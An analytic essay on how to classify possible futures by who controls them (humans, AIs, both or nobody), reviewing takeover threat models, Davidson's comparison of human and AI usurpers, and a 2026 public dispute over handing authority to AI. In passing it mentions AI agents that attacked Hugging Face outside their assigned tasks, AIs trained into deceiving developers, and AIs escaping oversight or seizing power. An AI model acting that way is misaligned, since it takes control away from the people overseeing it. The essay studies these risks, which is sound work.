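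Asking about legitimacy deals with that problem better. If the ruler took power without consent and nobody can remove him, his rule is illegitimate whatever he is made of. This groups Case 5 with the dictator in Case 2, which seems right to anyone worried about tyranny. However, observers must settle disputes about legitimacy before they can classify anything, and they lose information needed to prevent a takeover. A company needs checks on its chief executive to stop her from uploading herself and seizing power, whereas it needs to find out an AI's goals to stop the AI from seizing power for its own ends.

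## Separating who decides from whose values prevail

To describe a future properly, we need to know both who controls it and whether the result reflects human values. We can't tell whether people are deciding if we classify controllers only by their values, or how controllers use their power if we know only whether they are humans or AIs.

"Human values" could mean what people want now, or what they would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully. On the first reading, a future that people freely chose could violate their values only by mistake. The second reading is more useful here, and it doesn't require objective moral facts. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that people who doubt such facts can consider instead the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. In the table, "human values" means the values of people in general, not those of whoever is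 in charge.

| Who is in control | The result reflects human values | The result doesn't reflect human values |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Voters share the gains from AI, end extreme poverty and settle space slowly enough to change their minds | Voters create billions of digital workers without checking whether they suffer, and later generations learn that they did |
| AIs | AIs run every government and nobody can dismiss them, but people live long and varied lives | AIs cover the Earth's farmland with computing equipment until people starve |

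People most often overlook the case of a good AI government. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best possible future if the systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. The case where voters choose badly is also easy to miss, because nobody has seized power and no AI has disobeyed.

The row for humans covers very different arrangements. The dictator in Case 2 belongs in it whether he is kind or cruel, and so do the citizens in Case 4 if their amendments to the AIs' charter work. Case 3, the race with no one in charge, belongs in neither row, although competition might still give people some of what they want.

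### A definition that joins the two questions

By one common definition, AI takeover happens when AI systems with goals that aren't desirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This combines a condition about control (who decides) with a condition about values (whether their goals are desirable). Only the cell with the starving humans clearly meets both. If a benevolent AI seized every government by force and nobody could ever remove it, that wouldn't be a takeover by this definition. The definition also has no name for voters who choose badly, or for a human dictatorship.

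People who disagree about values will also disagree about whether a takeover has happened. Suppose an AI government bans meat. Some people think the ban is long overdue and others think it is tyrannical. Both groups could agree that the AIs made the law and that no human can repeal it, yet disagree about whether AIs had taken over.

Goals also don't reliably predict results. An AI that cared only about money might run hospitals well because patients paid for good care, while a kind AI might cause a famine by mistake.

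The definition works well enough for listing disasters to prevent, but it can't help anyone decide whether AI control would be bad, because it excludes the cases in which AI control might be good.

### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson starts his argument by comparing an average future AI with a randomly chosen person. He expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards some selfishness, but developers can choose what they reward during training and can monitor a system's actions and even its thinking. Davidson accepts that this will be harder with superhuman systems, which developers might accidentally reward for deceiving them.

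The average AI or person doesn't seize power, so the relevant comparison is between the AIs and the people who would. Davidson thinks AI values are much more uncertain than human values, so very bad AIs may be more common than very bad people even if AIs are better on average. Suppose we score everyone's values, the scores follow a bell curve, and only those scoring below 30 would seize power.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
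|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 2.3% | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 20 | 6.7% | 21 |

With these invented numbers, AIs are better than humans on average, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do.

Davidson then points out that whether an agent seizes power depends less on whether its values are bad than on whether it respects the law, other people's freedom and attempts to correct it. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims. If bad values explain only half of takeovers, and the usurpers in the other half have average values for their kind, the average score is about 41 for AI usurpers and 38 for human ones. On these numbers, AI usurpers have the higher average unless bad values explain more than about two-thirds of takeovers.

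Davidson also thinks that the people most willing to take over the world are likely to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and that humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge. But a human ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. Davidson expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human, though a human who followed AI advice might do equally well. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

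This argument's evidence about AI character is weak. Davidson relies partly on how pleasant AI systems were when he was writing in 2025, but being polite to customers doesn't show what an assistant would do with absolute power. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 knew they were acting outside their assigned tasks. Davidson himself warns that developers will increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness. A system that had learned to avoid everything unnecessary to its task might fill the future with efficient activity of little value to anyone.

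Extinction is a more serious problem for his view. An AI with strange goals might have no use for humans, whereas a dictator usually wants people to admire or obey him. Survivors of a human takeover might also regain control, but nobody can recover from extinction. This objection is weaker if the dictator can replace his subjects with AI admirers or rule through institutions so secure that nobody ever overthrows them.

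Davidson mostly compares what usurpers would do with the future. Almost everybody would lose control in either kind of takeover, and he considers both serious dangers.

### Comparing civilisations

Some people who care about the very long run think we can predictably affect whether civilisation exists, but not how good it is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that this view gives them little long-run reason to prevent AI takeover. AIs that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so a civilisation would exist either way. To call the takeover bad for the long run, one has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one.

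Even extinction raises this problem. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were exactly 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Someone who valued all civilisations equally would then value preventing human extinction only a quarter as much as they first did.

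Anyone willing to compare a human civilisation with an AI one should also be willing to compare human civilisations with each other. MacAskill's example is a century that ends with either American or Chinese dominance. He argues that human futures which seem equally easy to imagine today probably still differ enormously in value, in response to the possible objection that all human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI future.

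He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the 20% risk would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Raising the futures that avoid such a loss to the best feasible level would gain 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much.

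The calculation assumes that a future under misaligned AI is worth roughly nothing. If the whole 20% risk came from AI takeover and AI-run futures were worth 5% of the best future, preventing takeover would gain only 1% of the best future's value. If they were worth 15%, preventing it would lose 1%. MacAskill presumably expects misaligned AIs to do much worse than that, but this is a judgement about their values, and it doesn't follow from the fact that they are AIs.

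### Citizens designed to agree

A future can match its inhabitants' values perfectly even if they have no control over it. For example, MacAskill describes a dictator who designs his subjects to support him. There could be very many such subjects, since MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen.

Suppose 30% of a dictator's one million citizens support him, and he then creates nine million more who all do. Support rises to 93%, although nobody has changed their mind. In a working democracy, policy depends on the citizens' values, but here the new citizens' values depend on the dictator's plans.

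Giving these citizens a fair vote wouldn't fully solve the problem. They could remove the dictator, but he knows they won't, because he chose what they want and therefore which policies they will vote for. If he later changed his mind and they didn't, they could outvote him, unless he could redesign them or keep adding voters with his new opinions.

Parents and schools also shape what people want, so some influence over the next generation can't be enough to take away its control. A designer's influence probably differs in degree, since children routinely reject what their parents taught them and a designer could make that impossible. MacAskill worries that this could happen without a dictator. If every new generation were built to share its makers' morals, society could lose one of the ways it has corrected moral mistakes.

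Whether such a future reflects human values depends on whose values count. The designed citizens would say it reflects theirs perfectly. The million original people, who would be only a tenth of the population, might think it monstrous.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief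 executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already criticised the idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control of the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

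Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on automating tasks.

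The participants often answered a claim about results with a claim about control, or the other way round.

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI will make better life-critical decisions than people | Values, because it predicts better results |
| People will end up handing authority to AI | Control, as a prediction |
| People should hand over authority in many cases | Both, because it recommends giving up control for better results |
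| Society shouldn't trade self-determination for efficiency or security | Control, as something worth keeping even if results are worse |
| Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight | Control of one company's systems |

Someone could consistently believe that AIs will decide better than people, that people will therefore hand over authority, and that people shouldn't do so. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes something like this attitude. In a Harvard lecture in October, he said the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (Harvard Crimson, 2026) quotes him as saying that people share the intuition that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good.

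Supporters of handover often cite self-driving cars, which show that AIs can do a task better than people. But the passenger still controls the route, so the example doesn't show that an AI should choose the destination.

Amodei's distinction has a similar problem in borderline cases. Mills points to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described, as a possibility rather than a plan, an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using judgements derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, so that economy would resemble the cell where AIs rule well. Even without a plan, people might delegate so many tasks to AIs that the AIs end up governing without anyone having decided that they should.

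Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the Axios framing was uncharitable, since people already let AIs make some decisions, and finds Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's past public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. Mowshowitz's more important complaint is that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. Apart from not building it, he knows of no alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad. If he is right, an executive's sincere wish for human control is weak evidence that humans will have it.

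### Does control matter in itself?

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's case for letting a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo objects that people under such an AI would have no say over their civilisation, even if they lived comfortably, and that it is hard to see where most of humanity would have consented.

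Two futures could have identical histories, with AIs making the same wise laws and people living equally well, except that in one of them the citizens could have overruled the AIs at any time. Someone who cares only about results has no reason to prefer either future, so anyone who prefers the one with the veto thinks control matters in itself. MacAskill's *Better Futures* leaves open whether control matters in itself, by setting aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process.

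People who care only about results can still want control as protection against mistakes. Suppose an AI government is worth 100 if its values are good and nothing if they are bad, people are 90% sure they are good, and human government is worth 70. Handing over power permanently is worth 90 on average. If people could detect bad values in time and return to human government, the average would rise to 97. People might also dismiss a good AI by mistake, but with these numbers the power to dismiss is worth keeping if they would dismiss a good AI less than about 26% of the time.

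If people were 99% sure of the AI's values, that limit would fall to about 2%. The case for control as insurance therefore weakens as trust in AI grows, which is why supporters of handover emphasize demonstrated performance. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and an AI's good performance while people can still dismiss it is limited evidence of what it would do once they no longer could.

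People may also be wrong about their own values, which is a reason to keep control even if an AI's values match ours exactly. An AI that perfectly carried out the values of 1700 would have preserved slavery in much of the world. MacAskill thinks the priority should be what he calls *viatopia*, in which many futures remain open and society can steer towards a very good one without knowing in advance what it looks like.

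The argument from self-rule supports human control in general less than it might seem to. The subjects of Case 2's dictator don't rule themselves just because their ruler is human. They have lost as much self-rule as they would have under an AI that nobody could remove. So if self-rule is what makes control valuable, any reason to prefer the dictator has to come from what he would do or from a better chance of removing him.

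## Drawing categories that cover every case exactly once

Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to a future controlled by humans alone, 25% to AIs alone, 20% to nobody, and 10% to humans and AIs together. If the only categories are "humans", "AIs" and "nobody", counting the last 10% under both "humans" and "AIs" brings the total to 110%, and if it counts under neither, the total is only 90%. Categories are *exhaustive* if every possible case belongs to at least one of them, and *mutually exclusive* if no case belongs to more than one.

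Covering every case exactly once doesn't make a classification useful. Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that asking whether the day of the month is a prime number would give two exhaustive categories but no insight. A good classification of futures should also separate those that call for different precautions, and it shouldn't separate futures over trivial differences.

### Sorting by share of control

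The simplest scheme divides control of the future into shares for humans, AIs, and processes that nobody steers, such as competition and accident. Shares of control don't add up to one, since two parties with vetoes can each block any decision but can't pass one alone. We pretend that the shares add up to one because it makes the tests easier to compare.

Under a majority test, whichever of humans or AIs steers more than half of the outcome is in control, and if neither does, nobody is. If humans steer 40%, AIs steer 40% and unsteered processes determine the other 20%, the label is "nobody", although humans and AIs together steer 80% of the outcome. The test gives every future exactly one label, but it groups futures that are mostly unsteered with futures that humans and AIs steer between them. If every three-way split were equally likely, half of all futures would be labelled "nobody", and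 in half of those, humans and AIs together would steer most of the outcome. Under the same assumption, requiring a two-thirds share would raise the "nobody" category to 78% of futures.

Defining control as having the largest share settles every case except a tie. But if humans had a share of 0.34 and AIs and unsteered processes had 0.33 each, humans would count as in control even though about two-thirds of the outcome doesn't depend on humans. Moving 0.01 from humans to AIs would put the AIs in control instead.

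Which group has the most influence also depends on whom we count together. Suppose humans have 40% of the influence, AIs have 35% and unsteered processes have 25%. Humans come first, but if they are split into two hostile blocs with 20% each and we count the blocs separately, AIs come first. Majorities have a similar problem, because people who together hold 60% of the influence may have no way to use it jointly.

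The most generous test counts a party as in control if it controls anything at all. This leaves very few futures uncategorized, but puts most of the others in more than one category. In Case 4, the AIs control ordinary policy and the citizens control the charter, so both count as in control. Even if AIs decided what happened to the whole galaxy, people who could choose their own dinner would still count. The category "nobody" would apply only if no agent controlled anything, which would practically require everyone to be dead.

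One way to remove overlaps is to put the categories in order and use the first that fits. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for events in which AI contributes to killing all or almost all humans. They class an event as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. Otherwise, they check whether states, institutions, individuals or AI had the intent, in that order.

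The order of the categories can change how a case is classified. Suppose a state starts a war, and its AI extends the killing to everyone for purposes of its own. This counts as killing by a state because states come before AI on the list, but the reverse order would make it killing by an AI. The order matters little to Critch and Tsimerman, who want to show how many routes to extinction people need to block, but it would matter a great deal in sorting futures by control. If we asked about AIs first, Case 4 would count as AI control, although the citizens can overrule the AIs.

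A fixed order also doesn't remove the need for judgement. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional killing, politicians promise to rubber-stamp their AI advisers' decisions, robots take over the economy, and solar panels replace farmland until most people starve. The machines also intentionally kill some violent protesters. Critch and Tsimerman elsewhere count a killing as intentional if it began with an intent to kill only some people, so a reader could argue that this story belongs in the AI category. They can reply that most of the deaths came from starvation, not from that intent.

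### Listing the controllers

A better method is to list everyone who controls the long-run future, then ask two yes-or-no questions about what kinds of controller are on the list. These have four possible pairs of answers.

| | No AI controller | At least one AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| No human controller | Nobody | AIs only |
| At least one human controller | Humans only | Humans and AIs |

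Asking whether any human is a controller and whether any AI is gives four cells: humans only, AIs only, both and neither. If every controller is either human or AI, and being a controller is a yes-or-no matter, each future belongs in exactly one cell. The familiar sorting into AIs, humans and nobody has only three labels, so futures in which humans and AIs share control are hard to place in it.

We also need a rule for which groups to list. If the dictator in Case 2 can bring about any outcome he chooses, then so can the dictator and his gardener together, as long as the gardener cooperates. By the same reasoning, the dictator and a powerless AI in a laboratory would form a controlling group, and the future would count as mixed. To avoid this, the list should include only groups that would lose control if any one member withdrew.

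The dictator would lose control if his AIs stopped working, but they can't decide to withdraw, so they are part of what Chin and colleagues call his system, not members of the group in control. Human soldiers can refuse orders, so a traditional dictator controls his country only together with enough of the people who carry out his orders. An AI army that refuses unlawful orders is harder to classify. If people set the rule about unlawful orders and can change it, the refusal counts as theirs. If nobody can change the rule and the army decides for itself what is unlawful, the army is a member of the group.

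### Where the conditions fail

Control comes in degrees, so deciding whether someone counts as a "controller" requires a standard. Chin and colleagues add that a person can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, as when a manager loses track of a task but still meets the year's target. The standard therefore has to apply to a particular matter. It might require getting the chosen outcome at least 90% of the time against expected opposition.

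The exact threshold for control is arbitrary, but it should be above 50%, because with a lower one, two opponents could both count as in control. A threshold of 99% would be too high, because almost no government in history would have met it on anything important, and nearly every future would fall under "nobody".

Some controlling groups contain both humans and AIs, so we can't classify every controller as one or the other. The natural rule is to count a future as "humans and AIs" if any controlling group needs members of both kinds. In Case 6, every controlling group needs both, because nothing passes without both sides' consent.

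In a council of ten humans and one AI that decides by majority, six humans can pass any motion, but so can five humans and the AI. Under this rule, the AI's one vote moves the future out of the "humans only" category. We could instead ask what each side could do if united, which would put the ten humans in control. This test seems right for a council that can hold a vote, but it works badly for the whole world. The humans in Case 3 might be able to stop the race if they were united, but they have no way to unite.

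Uploads and people who have merged with AIs may be neither clearly human nor clearly AI. The criteria for counting them as human conflict, so one has to choose a criterion or add a category. Adding a yes-or-no question for each new kind of controller doubles the number of cells each time, to eight with three kinds and 16 with four. It is simpler to add one category, "other", for any future with a controller who isn't clearly human or AI.

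The label also depends on the date. Assadi would count a civilisation run by AI systems as one in which humanity chose its future, if a group of humans had once decided what goals to give the systems. On the day of that decision, the controllers were human. Five hundred years later, if nobody could change the goals and the systems had no real alternatives, there might be no controller. Both labels are correct because they describe different dates. A clear question would name the date, such as "Who, at the start of 2100, can choose among the outcomes open to civilisation over the next 1,000 years?"

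The category can also depend on the region. If humans controlled some regions of the universe and AIs controlled others, the universe as a whole would count as "humans and AIs", so labeling each region separately is often more informative.

Uncertainty about who is in control doesn't need its own category. If a company's chief executive may have made a country's automated army secretly loyal to her, an observer might think there is a 70% chance that the government controls it and a 30% chance that she does. The army still has only one controller, and an "unknown" category would describe the observer's evidence rather than who controls the army.

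### Separating dictatorship from self-rule

The "humans only" category contains both the dictator in Case 2 and the citizens in Case 4. This is a serious fault in a scheme meant to help people avoid tyranny. One could divide the category by the size of the smallest group that can get its way, which is one person in Case 2 and just over half of those voting in Case 4 if a simple majority can amend the charter.

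The size of the smallest controlling group can mislead, though. Suppose a hereditary caste makes up 60% of the population, and its members settle everything by voting among themselves. The smallest controlling group is a majority of the caste, or about 30% of the population. That is far more than in a dictatorship, but the 40% outside the caste never have any say.

A better test is whether it matters who belongs to the winning group. If any 51% of voters can amend the charter, then people in general are in control. The same is true if any two-thirds can amend it, as long as people can actually assemble that many votes. In the caste state, swapping a member of the caste for an outsider could turn a winning group into a losing one, so a particular set of people is in control.

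This gives two categories, "people in general" and "particular people", which cover every case of human control without overlapping. However, "particular people" includes both a lone dictator and a country that denies the vote to a tenth of its adults. Anyone who needs to tell those apart can also record the size of the controlling group.

### How published schemes compare

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. If AIs killed everyone and built a cruel civilisation, the outcome would fit both the first and third categories. Checking for extinction first would place it only in the first.

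Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia, some people want an *enforced* one, and most people want a *desired* one. Scott Alexander gives an extreme example of the undesired kind, in which everyone has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop.

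These categories sort dystopias by what people want, not by what anyone can change, though the two sortings look similar. An enforced dystopia might have a human dictator or an AI government. An undesired one might have no controller, as in Alexander's example, or an AI ruler whom every human hates. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him would produce a desired dystopia while keeping all the control himself. Ord's scheme leaves out good futures, which is reasonable because he is classifying catastrophes.

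Sienicki and Sienicki use human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as endpoints, and accept that these may overlap. They define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. If only uploaded people remained to govern the galaxy, humanity would be extinct by this definition, even if we considered them human.

Critch and Russell start from responsibility. They modelled their scheme on fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure that they have covered every way a system can fail. For any harm that AI does to a whole society, they ask five questions in order:

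1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the cause is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, the effect was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
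5. Were they acting for a state? If so, this is weaponisation by a state, and if not, by criminals.

Each harm leaves the tree at the first "no" or reaches the end, so the six types cover every case without overlapping. But the types classify harms by how they began, and harms that begin the same way can differ in who ends up in control, if anyone does. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion within minutes. No single party was responsible, and people soon reversed the damage. Responsibility is just as diffuse in Critch and Russell's story of a "production web", but there automated companies trade more and more with one another until people can't stop them from using up farmland, water and oxygen. Nobody would be in control if each company had to keep up with the rest, but the companies' systems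 would be joint controllers if they could have agreed on a different course.

Sorting by responsibility can help a regulator decide where to intervene, but it can't replace a list of controllers. A state that uses AI as a weapon might end up ruling the world, start a war that nobody can stop, or lose control to the AI.

Some models of AI failure instead divide cases by whether any project or coalition gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it can overcome all opposition. If one does and its aims are bad enough, it causes a catastrophe. If no one does, humans may still lose control step by step to many AI systems. These two routes don't overlap, because the second requires that no one has such an advantage.

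Each route can still end with different controllers. The winning project might be a misaligned AI or a human clique with obedient AIs. On the gradual route, AIs might take control together, or their owners might use obedient AIs to compete until they had destroyed most of what they valued, leaving nobody in control. Models of this kind also tend to leave out worlds in which some powerful systems are aligned and others aren't, and worlds in which people lose control and later regain it.

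It is also unclear how large a lead has to be. Modellers sometimes use more than half of world output as an upper limit on what a winner would need, which resembles the majority-share test. But Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without owning close to half of its economy.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists several other divisions, including active or passive, intentional or unintentional, and decisive or accumulative. Choosing one term from each of these pairs gives eight kinds of loss of control, but you can't tell from any of them who gains control. If a criminal built an AI to escape oversight and serve him, the loss would be active, but a human would be in control. The paper's term "control inversion" is more specific, because it means the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control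 it.

Passive loss of control could count as either AI control or nobody's control because, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes, people may delegate decisions to AIs under competitive pressure as well as out of trust. The AIs are in control if they could have changed the outcome by deciding differently, but nobody is in control if competitors would have displaced any AI that did so.

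### A checklist

The following steps give each future one label. Steps 5 to 9 have to be done in this order because each applies only to futures that the earlier steps leave unlabelled.

1. Fix the matter, the region, the date and the period.
2. List outcomes that somebody could bring about and that differ in ways that matter.
3. For each agent or group, ask whether it could reliably get whichever of these outcomes it chose, against the opposition it would probably face. Past disagreements, dismissals and attempts to change the rules are the best evidence.
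4. Remove groups with spare members, and don't count tools that have no aims of their own as members.
5. If no controllers remain, the label is "nobody". Record separately whether anyone is still alive who might gain control later.
6. If any controller is not clearly human or AI, and doesn't consist simply of humans and AIs acting together, the label is "other".
7. If there are controllers of both kinds, or a controlling group needs members of both kinds, the label is "humans and AIs".
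8. If all the controllers are AIs, the label is "AIs only".
9. In the remaining futures, the label is "humans only". Ask whether it matters who belongs to the winning group, and add "people in general" or "particular people".

Whether the controllers' values are good is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change the label.

Step 3 is by far the hardest. Anyone who follows the steps will arrive at exactly one label, but two careful people could complete step 3 differently and so arrive at different labels.

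### Verdicts on the six cases

The table compares the checklist with two simpler tests. Under the first, whichever side makes most of the important decisions is in control, which is the easiest way to make the majority-share test countable. Under the second, anyone who controls anything counts as being in control. The table treats each case as describing the whole world and assumes that the AIs have their own aims, except in Case 2. It also counts the uploaded ruler as human because he descends from a human.

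| Case | Most decisions | Any control at all | Checklist | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. President who signs what an AI recommends | AIs | Humans and AIs | AIs only if she can't govern without the AI; humans only (particular people) if she can | "Any control" differs if she can't govern without it; all three differ if she can |
| 2. Dictator with obedient AIs | AIs | Humans | Humans only (particular people) | "Most decisions" differs |
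| 3. Race with no one in charge | AIs | Humans and AIs | Nobody | All three differ |
| 4. AIs under an amendable charter | AIs | Humans and AIs | Humans only (people in general), if amendments work | All three differ |
| 5. Uploaded ruler and his copies | Humans | Humans | Humans only (particular people) | They agree |
| 6. Humans and AIs with mutual vetoes | Nobody | Humans and AIs | Humans and AIs, if they can reach agreements | "Most decisions" differs |

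Counting decisions is easy, but it measures how much work people have delegated, so it gives the same answer for the first four cases, which include a dictatorship, a race that nobody controls and a working democracy. The "any control" test can't distinguish Case 3 from Case 4, although no two futures in the table differ more in how much say ordinary people have.

The checklist separates all of these cases, but four of its classifications depend on a condition. Three of the conditions appear in the table. The fourth applies to Case 5, which would become "AIs only" for anyone who thinks a ruler needs a living brain to count as human, or "other" for anyone who won't choose. In Case 6, if the two sides never agreed, the label would depend on which side the default favoured.

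Case 1 depends the most on facts that nobody can observe from the outside. If the president could refuse the AI's advice but not govern without it, she could stop the AI from steering but could not steer in its place. The AI would be in control only as long as she could be relied on to sign.

### When a scale is more useful

For some purposes it is better not to use categories. Suppose voters can get the policy they choose passed 99% of the time, and this falls by one percentage point a year because they depend more and more on AI. If control requires a success rate of at least 90%, they remain in control for nine years and lose it in the tenth, but the decline was visible from the first year. Anyone who wants to catch gradual disempowerment early needs to record the percentage.

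A scale also shows partial improvements. A safety measure that raised the chance of voters getting their way from 20% to 80% would be a great achievement, but that chance would still be below the 90% standard. Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, with humanity disenfranchised *to the extent that* humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, which is a compromise between a scale and a single cutoff.

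It is hard to decide what the scale should measure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the consequential capabilities of AI systems minus the capacity of people and institutions to govern them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is only shorthand until someone defines both for a particular assessment. They also point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that safeguards have become inadequate, and that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe. Chin and colleagues discuss the work of Nyholm, who thinks control has several dimensions and can be direct or indirect, robust or fragile. A single number would hide trade-offs between these dimensions, such as a government giving up direct command of its AIs in return for safeguards that are harder to break.

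Categories are more useful when the response depends on who is in control. Preventing a human coup requires checks on officials and executives, preventing an AI takeover requires knowing what the systems are trying to achieve, and ending a race requires an agreement among the competitors. Forecasters also need categories that cover every case exactly once so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

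The "nobody" category benefits most from a scale alongside it. Suppose that when humans and AIs want different things, humans get their way 70% of the time and AIs 30%. If control requires getting your way 90% of the time, nobody is in control. If the figures were reversed ten years later, the label would still be "nobody", but a scale would show the change.
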